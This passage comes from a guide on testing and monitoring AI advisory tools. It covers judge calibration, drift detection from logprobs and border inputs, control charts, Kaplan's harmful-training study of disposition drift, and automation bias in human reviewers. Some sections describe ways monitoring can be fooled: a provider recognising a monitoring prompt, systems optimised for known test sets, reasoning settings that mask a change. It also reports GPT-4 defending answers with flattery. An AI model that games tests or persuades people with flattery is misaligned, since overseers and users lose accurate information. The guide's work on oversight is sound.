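| The tool makes twice as many errors | 14.9% | 13.0% | 14.9% |
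| The judge's detection rate falls to 0.50 | 7.5% | 6.5% | 5.2% |
| The judge's false-alarm rate rises to 0.05 | 7.5% | 9.9% | 10.2% |

The detection rate can fall because the live claims are harder than the calibration claims. If experts labelled claims about payment dates but the new reports contain interpretations of contracts, the judge may miss more errors. The detection rate will also be lower on live claims if the calibration used planted errors that were too obvious. The tester should check the rates separately for each type of claim, although this splits an already small number of wrong claims into smaller groups.

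The judge's rates can also differ between tools. In Chen and colleagues' data, GPT-5.2's detection rate exceeded its false-alarm rate by 46 points when it compared Claude Opus 4 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but by only 14 when it compared Opus 4 with Gemini 2.5 Flash or Qwen3-235B. Each figure comes from 50 or fewer labels, so some of the difference may be chance. But a judge may well miss more of one tool's errors, particularly if it shares a model family with that tool. Suppose each of two tools gets 7.5% of its claims wrong, and the judge catches 70% of one tool's errors and 60% of the other's. A tester who used 70% for both would estimate the second tool's error rate at about 6.3%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* treats a shared calibration sample as a choice that testers must justify, and cautions that even a modest bias can put the wrong model ahead in a close comparison.

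The experts' mistakes carry over into the corrected error rate. If they wrongly label 2% of sound claims as false, a sample of 200 with 15 false claims will appear to contain about 19. The judge will correctly pass most of the extra ones, so its detection rate will appear to be 57%. The corrected error rate then rises from 7.5% to 9.3%. PPI has the same problem because it also treats the experts' labels as the truth. Having a second expert independently label the calibration claims is more useful than a better formula.

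An update to the judge can change both rates. If it raises the judge's false-alarm rate to 0.05, as in the last row of the table, a buyer who keeps using the old rates will conclude that the tool has become worse when it hasn't changed. The tester should record the judge's version and prompt, and rerun the judge on the calibration claims whenever either changes. This takes little work because the experts' labels are still valid.

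## Monitoring deployed tools for drift

Suppose a judge flagged 8% of an advisory tool's claims as unsupported in March and 12% in June. The tool may have got worse, the clients may have uploaded worse scans, or the judge may have become stricter. The buyer has to find the cause before deciding what to do, because switching vendors won't help if the judge has changed.

### Causes of changed findings

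In this table, the provider is the company that runs the language model, and the vendor is the company that sells the advisory tool.

| What changed | Example | Record to keep | Test that isolates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider's model or servers | The provider puts a new model behind an old name | The model version returned with each request | Send fixed prompts straight to the model, without the vendor's tool |
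| The vendor's prompts or search | The vendor halves the number of passages the search returns | The vendor's release log and the passages retrieved in each run | Run the old and new releases on the same files with the same model version |
| The clients' documents | More clients upload poor scans | A copy of every file | Rerun the old files and compare the results with the original ones |
| The rules the tool checks | A policy's threshold falls from £10,000 to £5,000 | Dated copies of each rule | Run the same files with the old rules and then the new ones |
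| The judge | The tester moves to a newer model | The judge's version and prompt | Have the current judge score the old reports again |

Rescoring March's reports is the quickest test because it needs no new runs of the tool. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026), two judges rated the same answers on a seven-point scale. They ranked the answers similarly, but the second judge scored them 0.36 points lower on average. Kaplan treats 0.3 points as the smallest difference of practical interest, so a tester who switched from the first judge to the second halfway through the year would have seen an apparent decline even if the tool had not changed.

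If the judge hasn't changed, the buyer reruns March's files with March's rules. If the results match the original ones, apart from normal variation between runs, the new documents or rules probably caused the drift. Otherwise, the vendor or the model provider changed something, and the buyer can send prompts directly to the model to help tell which.

A tool's results can change even when the provider hasn't changed the model. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's servers degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them, and at their peak affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) write in *RADE* that a tool may send a request to a model too weak to handle it, so the buyer's log should also record which model handled each request.

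Without such records, the causes are hard to separate. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) describes a small trial in which a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day, but a test for safe encoding failed the next. The researchers suspected an unannounced change to the provider's systems, but ordinary variation between runs could have had the same effect.

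### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compares the answers that the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, both long obsolete, gave to the same questions. On the task of identifying whether a number was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

Critics objected that the researchers had mistaken changed behaviour for lost ability, and the study's data support much of this objection. Half of the 1,000 numbers were prime, and the June version of GPT-4 called 98.7% of the numbers composite. (The paper prints 99.7%, but its two components, 49.9% and 48.8%, add up to 98.7%.) A model that always answers "composite" scores 50% on this mix, 100% on composite numbers alone and zero on primes alone, so the score is weak evidence of its arithmetic ability.

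The prompts also told the models to reason step by step. The March version of GPT-4 did so, and its answers averaged 638 characters, while the June version's averaged four. Without that instruction, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, so about three-quarters of the drop disappears.

A buyer whose tool relied on that instruction would have received worse findings in June whichever side was right. But a vendor can often restore changed behaviour with a new prompt, and must switch models if the ability is lost. A monitor should therefore record the length and format of reports as well as their accuracy, to help tell the two apart.

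The changes were too large to be noise. On another arithmetic task, 67.6% of GPT-4's answers differed between the versions, but only 2.8% or 7.0% differed when the study reran an unchanged version. OpenAI had labelled the two versions with different dates, so the study shows that updates matter, but not that providers make them secretly. *ChatLog* (2023) tracked ChatGPT over several months and found that its scores moved in steps, as expected if OpenAI updated it from time to time.

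### Detecting a change from token probabilities

Running a large set of questions every day is expensive. The DailyBench project tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper way to detect drift, which is to track the model's log probabilities.

Some services return the probabilities of the most likely next tokens along with the answer, in the form of logarithms (logprobs). The method sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply and records these logprobs. They fluctuate slightly between identical requests, so the method repeats the request several times in each of two periods and compares the averages:

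S = (1/n) × Σ |a₁(i) − a₂(i)|

Here a₁(i) and a₂(i) are token i's average logprobs in the two periods, and n is the number of tokens. If three tokens had probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% in the earlier period and 50%, 40% and 10% in the later one, S would be (0.18 + 0.29 + 0) / 3, or about 0.16.

The method uses a permutation test to check whether such a value could be due to chance. It pools the samples from both periods, splits them at random many times and calculates S for each split. If only 1% of the random splits give a larger S than the actual split, the p-value is 0.01. The test doesn't require any assumption about how the logprobs fluctuate.

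A one-letter prompt is enough to detect a change because most updates alter all of a model's parameters, which also affects its responses to unrelated prompts. Chauvin and his co-authors tested their logprob method on 290 altered versions of five small models. It separated altered from original models with an AUROC of 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a test that used 100 algebra questions. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly monitoring would cost $0.14 a year with logprobs and $332 with the algebra questions.

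They then watched 189 endpoints (addresses where a company serves a particular model) from ten companies every hour for more than four months. Their alarm compared two adjacent windows of 24 samples and went off when S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. It flagged 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, a rate of 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three involved open-weight models, whose users might have expected more stability because the weights are public.

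Nobody has confirmed these changes. The researchers asked four companies about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI would not give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The strict alarm would also have missed small changes. It detected no changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, but with a combined 6.9 years of observation, the 95% upper bound is about 0.4 large changes per endpoint per year.

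The method's main limitation is that it needs logprobs, which only 164 of the 710 responding endpoints (23%) returned on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers' models. A provider could also recognise the monitoring prompt and keep giving it the old answer. A buyer can run the method herself only if she knows which model her tool runs on and can reach the same endpoint. Otherwise she has to ask the vendor to run it.

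### Detecting a change from the answers alone

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) describes a way to detect changes to a model without logprobs. At temperature zero, most prompts always produce the same first token, so a small change to the model has no visible effect. But some prompts leave two tokens almost exactly tied, and repeated requests return sometimes one and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the model can break the tie, after which only one of them appears.

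The method finds such prompts, which the researchers call border inputs, by sending many one-token prompts three times each and keeping those that get more than one answer. It samples each border input 50 times as a reference, then three more times at every check. If two output tokens are equally likely, all three samples will match by chance a quarter of the time, so one border input is not enough. With five border inputs, the three samples would match for every input only about 0.1% of the time.

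At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly monitoring with an AUROC of 0.9 would cost about $2.20 a year. The closest competing method that also uses only the model's answers would cost $67 a year and reach 0.88. The researchers found border inputs at 78% of 131 endpoints, but the method failed at two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning and therefore its first token.

A later live test of 53 endpoints over 23 days detected eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. The eight changes amount to about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the logprob study. The higher rate doesn't show that changes became more frequent, because the later test covered mainly inexpensive endpoints and used a different alarm.

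### What providers disclose

Many model names are aliases, which point to whatever version the provider currently recommends. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that the name "deepseek-chat" stayed the same through ten documented releases in 19 months. Pinning a version means requesting a dated or otherwise fixed version instead of an alias.

Abraham and Bucknall checked the public documents of nine providers:

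| What the provider offers | Providers out of nine |
|---|---|
| Dated or numbered versions | 9 |
| Public release notes | 8 |
| Documentation of a version that users can pin | 5 |
| Notes on how existing versions' behaviour has changed | 4 |
| A list showing which version each alias points to | 2 |
| A way for outsiders to verify which version is running | 0 |

One researcher did the scoring and another audited the evidence, so different scorers might change a few marks. The zero in the last row matters most to a buyer. Pinning a version reduces the risk of an unannounced change, but she still has to trust the provider to supply the version she requested. Pinning also doesn't keep the vendor's prompts, search or filters constant. The host Replicate comes closest to a solution, because it identifies each deployment by a code calculated from its contents.

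Six of the nine providers also have terms that restrict or could discourage benchmarking, so a buyer's contract should explicitly permit monitoring.

### Detected changes that leave findings intact

A sensitive detector will also flag changes that don't matter. In one case from the logprob study, the tokens' text changed but their probabilities did not, probably because the host had made a superficial change to how it converted tokens to text.

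Kaplan's September 2026 study measured how cost-saving changes affect the quality of a model's answers. Storing a model's parameters with less precision (quantization) makes it cheaper to run and alters every token probability. When a 7-billion-parameter model used 4-bit parameters instead of 16-bit ones, the judged quality of its answers stayed within 0.3 points of the original on a seven-point scale. With 3-bit parameters, quality fell by 0.5 points for English prose and 1.1 points for multi-step mathematics. Skipping some of the model's layers reduced the number of mathematics problems it solved from 19 of 27 to 6, but lowered its score for English prose by only 0.7 points.

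A probability alarm is a reason to test the findings, not evidence that they have got worse. Each type of task should be tested separately, because a change that barely affects summaries can make calculations unreliable.

### Measuring what a monitor can detect

A monitor that reports "no change" is useful only if the buyer knows how large a change it could have missed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, October 2026) describes a way to find this out. A disposition here is a model's tendency to behave in a certain way, such as refusing harmful requests.

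Kaplan trained copies of two small open-weight models on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of answers that were subtly harmful. He then asked the copies unrelated questions, such as whether they would accept more access than their task needed. A separate model classified each reply as acceptable or not.

He began with a null test, in which every copy answered each question twice. The true difference between two samples from the same copy is zero, so any measured difference is noise. It was typically about 3 percentage points. On the main set of questions, the 95% interval excluded zero for 2 of 40 copies, the number expected by chance.

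The harmful training then provided changes of known size for testing the monitor. A sound monitor should show little change when 1% of the training answers are harmful and a large change when all of them are. With reasoning on, training on only harmful answers lowered the share of acceptable replies by 12 points, so the monitor could detect a real change.

Kaplan also separated the sources of noise. The classifier gave the same label 98.5% of the time when it scored the same replies twice, and it accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability in a comparison. Most of the rest came from randomness in the models. When the classifier adds this little noise, a tester gains more from adding questions than from using a better classifier.

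Finally, he calculated how large a change the monitor could miss. The smallest change it would detect 80% of the time is 2.8 standard errors. With 30 questions, each in six wordings, this was about 3 points for the model with reasoning on and 6.5 to 11 points in the other main comparisons. When a comparison found no change, he reported a range that contained its 90% interval, such as "within 3 points either way". That range is somewhat too narrow because the interval doesn't account for variation between servers, which was up to 3 points for the unmodified model.

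### Why reasoning settings matter

One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers or reply directly. Kaplan tested the same trained copies both ways. The table shows the change in acceptable replies compared with a copy trained only on correct advice:

| Harmful share of the training answers | Reasoning on (points) | Reasoning off (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
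| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

At 75%, a test with reasoning on would have missed a large change in the model. Even 256 tokens of reasoning cut the measured drop at that level from about 21 points to 5.

Kaplan offers three explanations, which may all be partly right. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have mainly changed the model's direct answers. Reasoning may also let the original safety training take effect again. Finally, with reasoning on, about 97% of replies were acceptable before the harmful training, which is near the top of the scale, where differences are compressed. This compression is too small to hide a drop of 30 points.

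The experiment used small models and deliberate harmful training, so it doesn't show how often a provider's update has this effect. But vendors sometimes shorten or switch off reasoning to save money. A buyer should record the reasoning setting as part of the tool's version and run her tests at every setting the vendor might use.

### Whether a constant judge's biases cancel

Kaplan argues that a monitor doesn't need a judge more capable than the model it tests, because mistakes the judge makes both before and after an update cancel out in the comparison. He recognises an exception for changes that fall entirely within the judge's blind spots.

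The correction formula from the previous section allows a check. If the judge's detection rate D and false-alarm rate F stay the same while the true error rate goes from r₁ to r₂, the change in the share of claims it flags is:

p₂ − p₁ = (r₂ − r₁) × (D − F)

Kaplan is right about the null test, because if the true error rate doesn't change, the expected share of flags doesn't either, however biased the judge is. But the judge's mistakes make a real change look smaller, just as they do with differences between tools. With the rates used earlier (0.70 and 0.03), a rise of 10 points in the error rate appears as a rise of only 6.7 points in the share of flags.

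When checked, the classifier Kaplan used for medical answers passed every sound answer but caught only 77% of the harmful ones. With reasoning off, it labelled 42% of answers harmful at the 75% level. If it missed the same share of harmful answers there, the true figure was about 55%.

A more serious problem arises when an update changes the kinds of error a tool makes. Suppose the tool's error rate rises from 7.5% to 10.6%, but the new errors are more plausible, so the judge's detection rate falls from 0.70 to 0.50. The judge flags 8% of claims before and after the update, so the monitor shows no change. This can happen even if the judge is unchanged and still detects half of the errors. A null test can't reveal the problem, because it compares two samples that contain the same kinds of error.

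The tester needs to keep the judge constant, but that alone is not enough. After a major update to the tool, experts should label a fresh sample of the new version's claims so that the tester can remeasure the judge's detection rate.

### A monitoring routine

The buyer starts with a reference set of, say, 200 cases, each a control in a company's files that experts have judged sound or defective. She freezes the files, the rules and the experts' answers, and doesn't show the vendor those answers. She also records the reasoning setting and the versions of the model, the tool and the judge, and asks the vendor to keep as many of these fixed as it can.

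Before monitoring begins, she runs the unchanged tool on the set at least ten times to measure its normal variation. She then reruns the set every week or month, depending on cost. If logprobs or border inputs are available, she can also run a cheap check every day.

Chishti and colleagues recommend a separate pass mark for each type of risk, because an overall score can hide a serious failure. For example, a buyer might require the tool to find every planted payment that lacks a second signature, but accept a score of 80% on contract interpretation questions. In the researchers' trial of 25 prompts on several Claude models, database and login code stayed stable, while structured data output often broke.

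Providers eventually retire pinned versions. Before that happens, the buyer should run the old and new versions side by side, because afterward she will have only the old version's stored reports to compare against.

### Comparing two versions on the same cases

Suppose the old version is right on 160 of the 200 cases and the new one on 148:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
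| Old version right | 142 | 18 | 160 |
| Old version wrong | 6 | 34 | 40 |
| Total | 148 | 52 | 200 |

Only the 24 cases where the versions differ help show which is better. If the update made no difference, each of these would be as likely to go from right to wrong as from wrong to right, and the chance of 18 or more going from right to wrong would be 1.1%. Doubling this to allow for an equally large improvement gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.02. This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test.

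Accuracy fell by 6 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 11 points. If the buyer compared only the totals, as if each version had received different cases, the p-value would be about 0.15 and she would probably miss the decline. Comparing the versions case by case removes the variation that comes from some cases being harder than others.

As with sampled claims, errors from the same company may share a cause, so the buyer should read the changed cases before relying on the p-value. If 12 of the 18 new errors come from one workbook that failed to load, those 12 errors are the result of a single fault.

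If 10 cases change from correct to incorrect and 10 change the other way, accuracy stays the same, and the 90% interval runs from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 4. The buyer can rule out a larger change in accuracy, but ten companies may still have lost a correct finding. If two runs of the old version usually differ on only four cases, a difference of 20 means the update has changed the tool's behaviour, even though its score is the same.

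### Control charts

Comparing two versions works well when the buyer knows the date of an update. To detect undisclosed changes, she can plot the number of cases the tool gets right each week on a control chart, which has limits based on normal variation.

Suppose the unchanged tool averages 160 correct cases, and two of its runs typically differ on 20 cases. The standard deviation of one run is then √(20/2), or about 3.2 cases. The usual limits are three standard deviations either side of the average, here about 150 and 170, so a result of 148 would trigger an alarm. The textbook formula for a proportion would give 5.7, but it is meant for runs on new cases, so its limits would be much too wide for a frozen set.

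The buyer can test how sensitive the chart is by making changes of known size. If she removes the decisive page from 8 cases that the tool normally gets right, the expected score falls to 152, and the chart will raise an alarm in only about a third of runs. If she removes it from 16 such cases, the chart will raise an alarm in about 98% of runs.

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart is better at detecting small, lasting declines, and Chauvin and colleagues suggest trying one with logprobs. Each week the buyer takes the shortfall from 160, subtracts an allowance of half a standard deviation (1.6), and adds the result to a running total that can't fall below zero. The alarm goes off when the total exceeds five standard deviations, or 16:

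| Week | Correct cases | Shortfall | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 158 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 155 | 5 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 154 | 6 | 8.2 |
| 4 | 156 | 4 | 10.6 |
| 5 | 152 | 8 | 17.0 |

None of these results is below the ordinary chart's limit of 150, but together they trigger the CUSUM alarm in week five.

### Retesting and repeated tests

The buyer should retest the tool if either chart shows an alarm, if an alarm from the daily check persists, or if they are notified of a change to the model, prompts, search, reasoning setting or rules. After a chart alarm, the buyer should also review the reports issued since the last good run, because they may contain the same fault.

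Frequent testing produces false alarms. If the buyer tests an unchanged tool every month and treats any p-value below 0.05 as a real change, she has about a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. The p-value of 0.02 in the example is good evidence if she ran one planned comparison after a known update. It is much weaker evidence if it is the lowest of 12 monthly results, because 12 tests of an unchanged tool would produce a value that low about 24% of the time. The wider limits of an ordinary control chart reduce the chance of a false alarm in a year to about 13%, even with weekly runs.

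These figures assume independent tests, but monthly comparisons with the same baseline run aren't independent. If the tool was lucky in that run, every later month will look worse. In Kaplan's work on cost-saving changes, comparisons that shared a single baseline run had a correlation of 0.49. Averaging two baseline runs lowered it to 0.12. This is another reason to run the unchanged tool several times at the start.

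The buyer can confirm an alarm on a second set of cases. If she requires a p-value below 0.05 on both sets, with the change in the same direction, the chance of a false alarm in a year of monthly tests falls to about 1.5%.

### Keeping the reference set secret

Every run exposes the files to the vendor and usually to the provider. The vendor might adjust its prompts until the tool does well on those files, or the files might end up in a model's training data. Abraham and Bucknall warn that providers may optimise for known test sets while their systems drift elsewhere. Scores on the control chart would then stay flat, or even rise, while clients' reports got worse.

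The contract should forbid the vendor from keeping the files or using them for development, but the buyer also needs a way to detect leakage. She can randomly divide her cases into a set for regular use and a reserve that she holds back. Suppose that after a year the tool is right on 180 of 200 regular cases (90%) but only 78 of 100 from the reserve. The random split should make the two sets about equally hard. Chance would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time, so leakage is the most likely explanation.

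Reserve cases are no longer secret once she submits them, so she has to keep adding new ones. Replacing a quarter of the regular set every three months limits the damage from a leak. At each replacement, she should run the old and new cases once on the same version of the tool, so that she doesn't mistake a change in the set's difficulty for drift.

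## Experiments on human reviewers

Vendors and advisory firms often promise that a person will review the tool's report before it goes out. The review does little good unless the reviewer finds errors, and people sometimes accept a machine's output with less checking than the evidence calls for, a tendency known as automation bias. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), this bias leads to two kinds of error. A reviewer makes an error of commission when she follows wrong advice, for example by accepting a "low" rating for a failing control. She makes an error of omission when she misses a problem the tool did not flag, such as three unsigned payments missing from the draft.

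### What "a human reviewed it" shows

Suppose that 7.5% of a tool's claims are wrong, and that the reviewer also marks 5% of the sound claims as faulty. The chance that a claim she passes is wrong depends on her detection rate:

| Reviewer's detection rate | Share of passed claims that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.8% |
| 70% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 4.1% |
| 20% | 6.4% |
| 5% | 7.5% |

In the last row, the reviewer marks false and sound claims equally often, so her review doesn't help tell them apart. Without the detection rate, a client can't tell which row applies. The table also doesn't cover omissions, which she can find only in the client's files.

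AI output described as "reviewed" may not have been read in full. Accounting Today's *Errors in Deloitte report underscore need for care with AI* cites a McKinsey survey in which 27% of respondents at organisations using generative AI said that employees review all AI-generated content before use. A similar share said that people check 20% of it or less.

### Consultants and physicians who received wrong advice

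The best-known experiment on professionals is *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), in which Dell'Acqua and co-authors gave consultants at Boston Consulting Group access to GPT-4. On tasks the model handled well, consultants who used it were about 25% faster and did better work. The researchers had also chosen a task that looked like ordinary consulting but that the model handled badly. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, restates the results for that task:

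| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 37.7 minutes |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 30.9 minutes |
| GPT-4 and an overview of prompting | 60.0% | 26.2 minutes |

The drop of 14 to 24 points shows that professionals can do worse with an AI tool than without one, and the overview of prompting did not prevent this. The drop can't be used to estimate how often AI misleads consultants in ordinary work, since GPT-4 is obsolete and the researchers deliberately chose a task it would fail. Lijo points out that the consultants may have trusted the model too much, or checked little because a wrong answer in an experiment has few consequences for them. The published data fit both explanations.

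*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a more direct test, conducted between June and August 2025. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers left the recommendations unchanged for half the physicians and put deliberate errors into three of the six for the other half. About 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

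Three assessors who did not know which group each physician was in scored the physicians' reasoning. The average score was 84.9% in the group given only sound recommendations and 73.3% in the group given some flawed ones, a difference of 14 points after adjustment (95% interval 8 to 20). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. These averages include three cases in which both groups saw sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the second group's first choice was right in only about 62% of the cases with flawed advice.

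However, the trial had no group without AI, which limits what it shows about automation bias. Physicians who saw a wrong recommendation also went without the help of a correct one, and some of them might have reached the wrong diagnosis on their own.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts first judged without AI whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a sample, then judged again after seeing the AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times. They corrected their own mistake in 29 cases and abandoned a correct judgement in 38, or 7% of all assessments. The difference between 29 and 38 could easily be due to chance. The 7% understates how persuasive wrong advice was, because the 560 assessments include those where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone.

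Results from one group may not apply to another. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used online crowd workers, who had no stake in the task and earned more by working fast. The studies of experts doing realistic work found much weaker effects or none. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants from the US military academy at West Point were less likely than the general public to follow wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks. A firm's own reviewers may therefore be more careful than crowd workers, or less careful than pathologists who know that researchers are watching them.

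### Auditors and lawyers

There is less direct evidence on auditors. *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, by Holmstrom and Peters, proposes two experiments based on the theory that automation makes auditors less motivated and their later judgements worse, but it has no results.

The closest completed experiment involved a data analytic, which is a conventional software test for unusual figures. AlphaGalileo's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* reports that 54% of the auditors who had developed the analytic followed up a warning sign of fraud, compared with 26% of those who had inherited it. A reviewer of an advisory tool's report always inherits the analysis, so if the effect carries over, she will be less likely to pursue a warning sign than a colleague who did the analysis by hand.

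In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), 71 people tested AI systems for harmful behaviour, with and without AI assistants. The assistants raised the share of successful attacks from 4.0% to 14.2%, but participants often accepted the assistants' assessments and draft reports with little change. That alone doesn't show that they reviewed the work poorly, because a good draft needs few changes.

Auditors can also make the opposite mistake and discount sound advice. Gies Business (2026) describes two experiments that tested whether auditors weigh AI-supported advice from specialists more objectively after writing about their own strongest professional skills. A firm that measures only missed errors would overlook reviewers who reject correct findings.

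*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) reports more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and the number has grown every year despite court sanctions. The count doesn't show how often lawyers catch false citations, because some filers were representing themselves and nobody knows how many false citations lawyers caught before filing. But it shows that the threat of punishment hasn't been enough to make everyone check.

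Lawyers interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) thought misreadings of real cases were harder to catch than invented cases. One public defender gave the example of asking a tool whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The tool might answer that the courts are split and cite a real case that doesn't support that answer.

### What changes the detection rate

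**Forming a view first.** *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that people rely less on AI when they have to decide before seeing its recommendation. This is only a partial remedy, because the pathologists decided first and still gave up 38 correct judgements. It is also slow, since the reviewer does much of the work herself. A firm could reserve it for high-risk areas, for example by having the reviewer rate payment controls from the ledger before she opens the tool's report.

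**Explanations and linked sources.** An explanation can make wrong advice more convincing. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study in which physicians agreed with a model's diagnoses more often when it explained them, even though the explanations contained their own errors. According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking the answer easier than solving the task alone. For example, a reviewer can easily check a finding about unsigned payments from a link to the three ledger lines, but not from two paragraphs on why dual approval matters.

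The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. A reviewer who can approve a finding with one click but has to fill in a form to reject it will probably reject too few findings.

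In a field experiment by MIT and Accenture, 140 Accenture research professionals worked with text from a language model (Fortune, 2024). One group saw highlights for statements that were probably correct, probably wrong or missing. A second group saw highlights only for probable errors and omissions, and a third saw none. *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that highlighting can help people catch errors and omissions. The researchers concluded that using two kinds of highlight gave the best balance of accuracy and speed (MIT Sloan). People helped to produce the highlights, so an automatic system might do worse (*With Generative AI, Overconfidence Is a Vice*).

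The best automatic citation checker that Liu and colleagues describe, using GPT-5, caught 84.4% of planted citation errors. But its F1 score was 55%, which implies that only about 41% of its warnings were right. A reviewer who finds that most warnings are wrong may start to ignore them all.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a related aid on 72 physicians in a 2026 trial. Three of the six recommendations, this time from ChatGPT-5.1, again contained errors. One group saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a traffic light and a score for each recommendation, averaged from the ratings of three models from different families. This group's reasoning scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light. It also doesn't show that physicians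 became more sceptical in general, because a red light marked the cases to doubt. The light will be green if all three models share ChatGPT's error.

Tools can also withhold output when their confidence is low, which researchers call selective prediction. A study of clinicians, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), found that this reduced the harm from wrong advice but increased false negatives, in which clinicians missed a condition that was present. Similarly, a reader of an advisory report might take the absence of a finding as a sign that the control is sound.

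Time pressure did not change how often the pathologists gave up a correct judgement (about 7%), but it seemed to make their errors larger. The comparison used 38 cases and no significance test, so it is weak evidence that reviewers can work safely to a deadline.

Lijo tested how being told an error rate affects checking, but the reviewers were AIs, so the result may not hold for people. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked short financial briefs, 30% of which contained a planted error. It could look up each of the nine figures in a brief, and its instructions penalized every lookup and every missed error. When Lijo told it the true error rate, no wrong figure got through. When he told it the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the 40. Adding a warning that the 3% was unverified barely helped. A human reviewer who believes a vendor's inflated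 accuracy figure has the same reason to check less.

Some reviewers ask the tool to justify a doubtful finding. Walsh, in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, describes a study of 72 Boston Consulting Group employees who used GPT-4 to choose a clothing brand for investment. Across 4,339 prompts, the researchers saw that when employees challenged an answer, GPT-4 usually produced more statistics, apologies and flattery in support of it. Downes objects that the model dates from 2023 and that the task may have had no correct answer, in which case defending a position is reasonable. Even if the objection holds, a reviewer who doubts the tool's count of unsigned payments is better off checking the ledger, because the tool's defence of its answer can't settle the number.

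### Measuring a firm's own reviewers

A firm can measure how often its reviewers catch errors by putting draft reports with known errors into their normal queue. This is the planted-defect test applied to people, with the errors planted in the report instead of the evidence. Experiments on other people can't supply the firm's own detection rate.

A coordinator takes 20 draft reports of 300 claims each and plants three errors in every draft. She might change £12,000 to £21,000 and leave the citation alone, attach a real page that doesn't support the claim, or lower a rating from "high" to "medium". She also deletes some true findings to test for omissions, and counts those separately. Experts verify 200 other claims in the same drafts, which serve as clean controls. The drafts then go to the usual reviewers with the usual deadlines:

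| | Reviewer marks it | Reviewer passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted error | 42 | 18 | 60 |
| Claim verified as sound | 10 | 190 | 200 |

The detection rate is 70% (95% interval roughly 57% to 81%), and the false-alarm rate is 5% (interval about 2% to 9%). Marks on other claims don't count as false alarms, because those claims may contain real errors.

Each report deliberately contains only three planted errors. Lijo cites research showing that people searching images often miss rare items, so a draft with 50 planted errors would probably overstate how well reviewers catch errors.

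The firm can tell reviewers that it sometimes plants errors, but not when. If the notice makes them more careful, that is a benefit, but the measured rate then applies only while the programme continues. The coordinator must list every planted error and hold each report until she has reversed them all, or the test will send false findings to a client.

Logging which sources each reviewer opens is also useful. In Lijo's experiment, the AI reviewer corrected the error every time it looked up a line that exposed it, and missed only errors it had never looked for. If human reviewers show the same pattern, they need more time or easier links, but if they open the right page and still pass the claim, they need training or a more expert colleague.

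There are too few results to rank individual reviewers. With ten reviewers, each sees about six planted errors. A reviewer who catches 70% of errors in the long run will catch three or fewer of six about a quarter of the time.

### The cost of checking

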